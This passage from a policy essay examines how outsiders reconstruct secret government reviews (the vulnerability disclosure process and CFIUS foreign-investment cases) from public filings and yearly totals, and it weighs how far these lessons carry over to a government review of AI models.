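| The process was "vaporware" (2015) | No released document newer than 2010 | Right about 2010–2013, too harsh on the later process |
| The covered words concerned offensive use (2015) | An older directive with the same words uncovered | Right |
| Which agencies sat on the board (2016) | The design group and the agencies' known interests | Nine of the ten named in 2017 |
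| The board reviewed flaws from foreign allies | The wording of the 2010 document | Wrong for flaws under certain agreements |
| The NSA promptly disclosed nine flaws in ten | A loose reading of the 91% figure | Unsupported; officials said it often used flaws first |
| The government kept fewer than ten flaws a year from 2014 (2016) | A leak and counts of flaws caught in use | Still untested |

Congress required ODNI to publish such a page for every year since 2018, but as of early 2025 only the one for 2023 was available. The page was also supposed to say how many of the disclosed flaws had been fixed, but ODNI wrote that the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Healey's estimate may no longer hold in 2026. *After the Flood* (2026), by Daniel and Healey, argues that AI is about to uncover so many flaws that the process will have to change.

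### How lawyers rebuild foreign investment cases

CFIUS must keep individual cases confidential, but its stages and time limits are public. A full filing, called a notice, starts a 45-day review. If concerns remain, the committee can investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary cases, and the President then has 15 days to decide. Companies can also file a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days.

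Lawyers and scholars combine these time limits with what the companies disclose. When a listed American company agrees to sell itself to a foreign buyer, the merger agreement often makes the sale conditional on CFIUS approval, and the company files the agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Later filings may include the date the committee accepted the notice. If 45 days pass without a decision, the case has almost certainly gone to investigation. If the companies withdraw and resubmit the notice, the committee probably still has concerns, because refiling restarts the review period.

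The chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor agreed in November 2016 to sell itself to Canyon Bridge, an investment fund that Reuters soon linked to Chinese government money. Lattice disclosed that the companies had refiled their notice more than once, so investors could see signs of trouble months before President Trump blocked the deal in September 2017.

Occasionally a filing reveals the committee's reasoning. In March 2018, while the chipmaker Broadcom was trying to take over its rival Qualcomm, Qualcomm published a letter from a Treasury official that explained the committee's concerns, which outsiders could not have inferred from the dates of the case. Broadcom was based in Singapore, but the letter was largely about China. Officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let Chinese companies take the lead in 5G mobile networks.

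Outsiders also identified personal data as a new concern before the rules spelled it out. In January 2018 the Chinese payments company Ant Financial gave up its purchase of MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company, after failing to win approval. Reuters reported that officials were worried about personal data that could identify Americans. Congress added sensitive personal data to the committee's governing law that August, and detailed rules followed in 2020. For many kinds of data, the rules applied to businesses that held information on more than a million people, a threshold that a lawyer could not have learned from the MoneyGram case.

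### Which cases do outsiders miss?

The Treasury, which chairs the committee, publishes yearly totals without naming the companies. These totals show how much an outsider would miss by counting only presidential orders, which are public.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Deals abandoned over unresolved security concerns | Presidential orders blocking a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 9 | 0 |
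| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 12 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 9 | 0 |

Thirty deals failed over security concerns in three years without a single presidential order. Companies usually give up before the President has to decide.

Outsiders can identify some of those cases from securities filings and press reports. Magnachip, a chipmaker listed in New York with most of its operations in South Korea, disclosed in 2021 that the committee had found national security risks in its planned sale to a Chinese investment firm. The companies dropped the deal that December, so it was probably one of the nine for that year. But no public list of names exists to confirm this, and a private company that gave up a sale to a private buyer might never have announced anything.

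Outsiders also tend to miss small investments, deals that the parties abandon before announcing them, and approvals that come with confidential conditions. Some companies never file. In 2023 the committee opened 60 inquiries into deals that nobody had submitted, and requested a filing in 13 of them. The gaming company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without seeking approval. The public did not learn that the committee wanted Kunlun to sell Grindr until Reuters reported it in 2019.

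The missing cases distort the apparent failure rate as well as the count. Companies refiled 43 of the notices they withdrew in 2023, so the 233 notices represent roughly 190 separate deals, and the nine security failures were about 5% of them. If outsiders had heard of six of those failures but only 18 of the other 180 or so deals, they would have seen a failure rate of 25% and thought the committee about five times as severe as it was.

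### Stages are easier to infer than thresholds

In both cases, outsiders were best at working out who took part and in what order. Many people must know these things for a process to function, and an agency's published duties often suggest why it would be involved. Thresholds were much harder to infer. Daniel's questions and the committee's letter on Qualcomm showed what officials cared about, but not how much of it would change a decision. Similarly, in the Section 215 case, listeners could tell that the secret reading of the law was broad, but not what data it covered.

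Outsiders usually learned about exceptions after somebody had used one in public. Even an accurate count could mislead people who didn't know what it left out.

Officials could have fixed the problem by publishing counts, without revealing how they hack or what they fear. Schwartz and Knake argued in 2016 that releasing an individual flaw could expose sources or methods, but yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and kept would not. Britain's GCHQ, the counterpart of the NSA, had just announced that it had disclosed 20 flaws in the first months of that year. The US government also publishes totals for some of its most secret surveillance powers. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025* continues a series that began in 2014. According to ODNI's announcement (2026), the report combines the statistics with context to help readers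 interpret them. Readers of the NSA's 91% figure needed the same kind of context.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A published total hides individual cases only if it covers many of them. CFIUS handles hundreds of filings a year, but only a few companies build the most capable closed models. If the government reported that it had restricted one of six models in a quarter, rivals could probably guess which one. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing yearly totals or ranges, such as "fewer than five".

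Outsiders also have fewer public events to work from when they study AI reviews. A listed company generally has to tell its shareholders when it agrees to be sold, which gives lawyers a date to count from. An AI developer doesn't have to announce that it has finished training a model or given it to the government. CFIUS also acts under a statute with fixed stages, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a buyer facing a presidential order must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A developer has no comparable right under the AI order.

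The AI framework should be easier to study than the VEP in one respect. AI developers know when they have handed over a model, and their staff can compare what officials told them with what happened. Under the VEP, when an agency keeps a software flaw secret, the company whose product contains it usually doesn't know that a review took place.

Both older reviews may also make outsiders look more accurate than they usually are, because nobody can check guesses about a process that the government never discloses. The White House did not publish the VEP charter until more than seven years after the original policy, and the first count took nearly fifteen. Officials could rewrite the AI framework several times in that period, so a document released at the end might not show which rules applied to a model in 2026.
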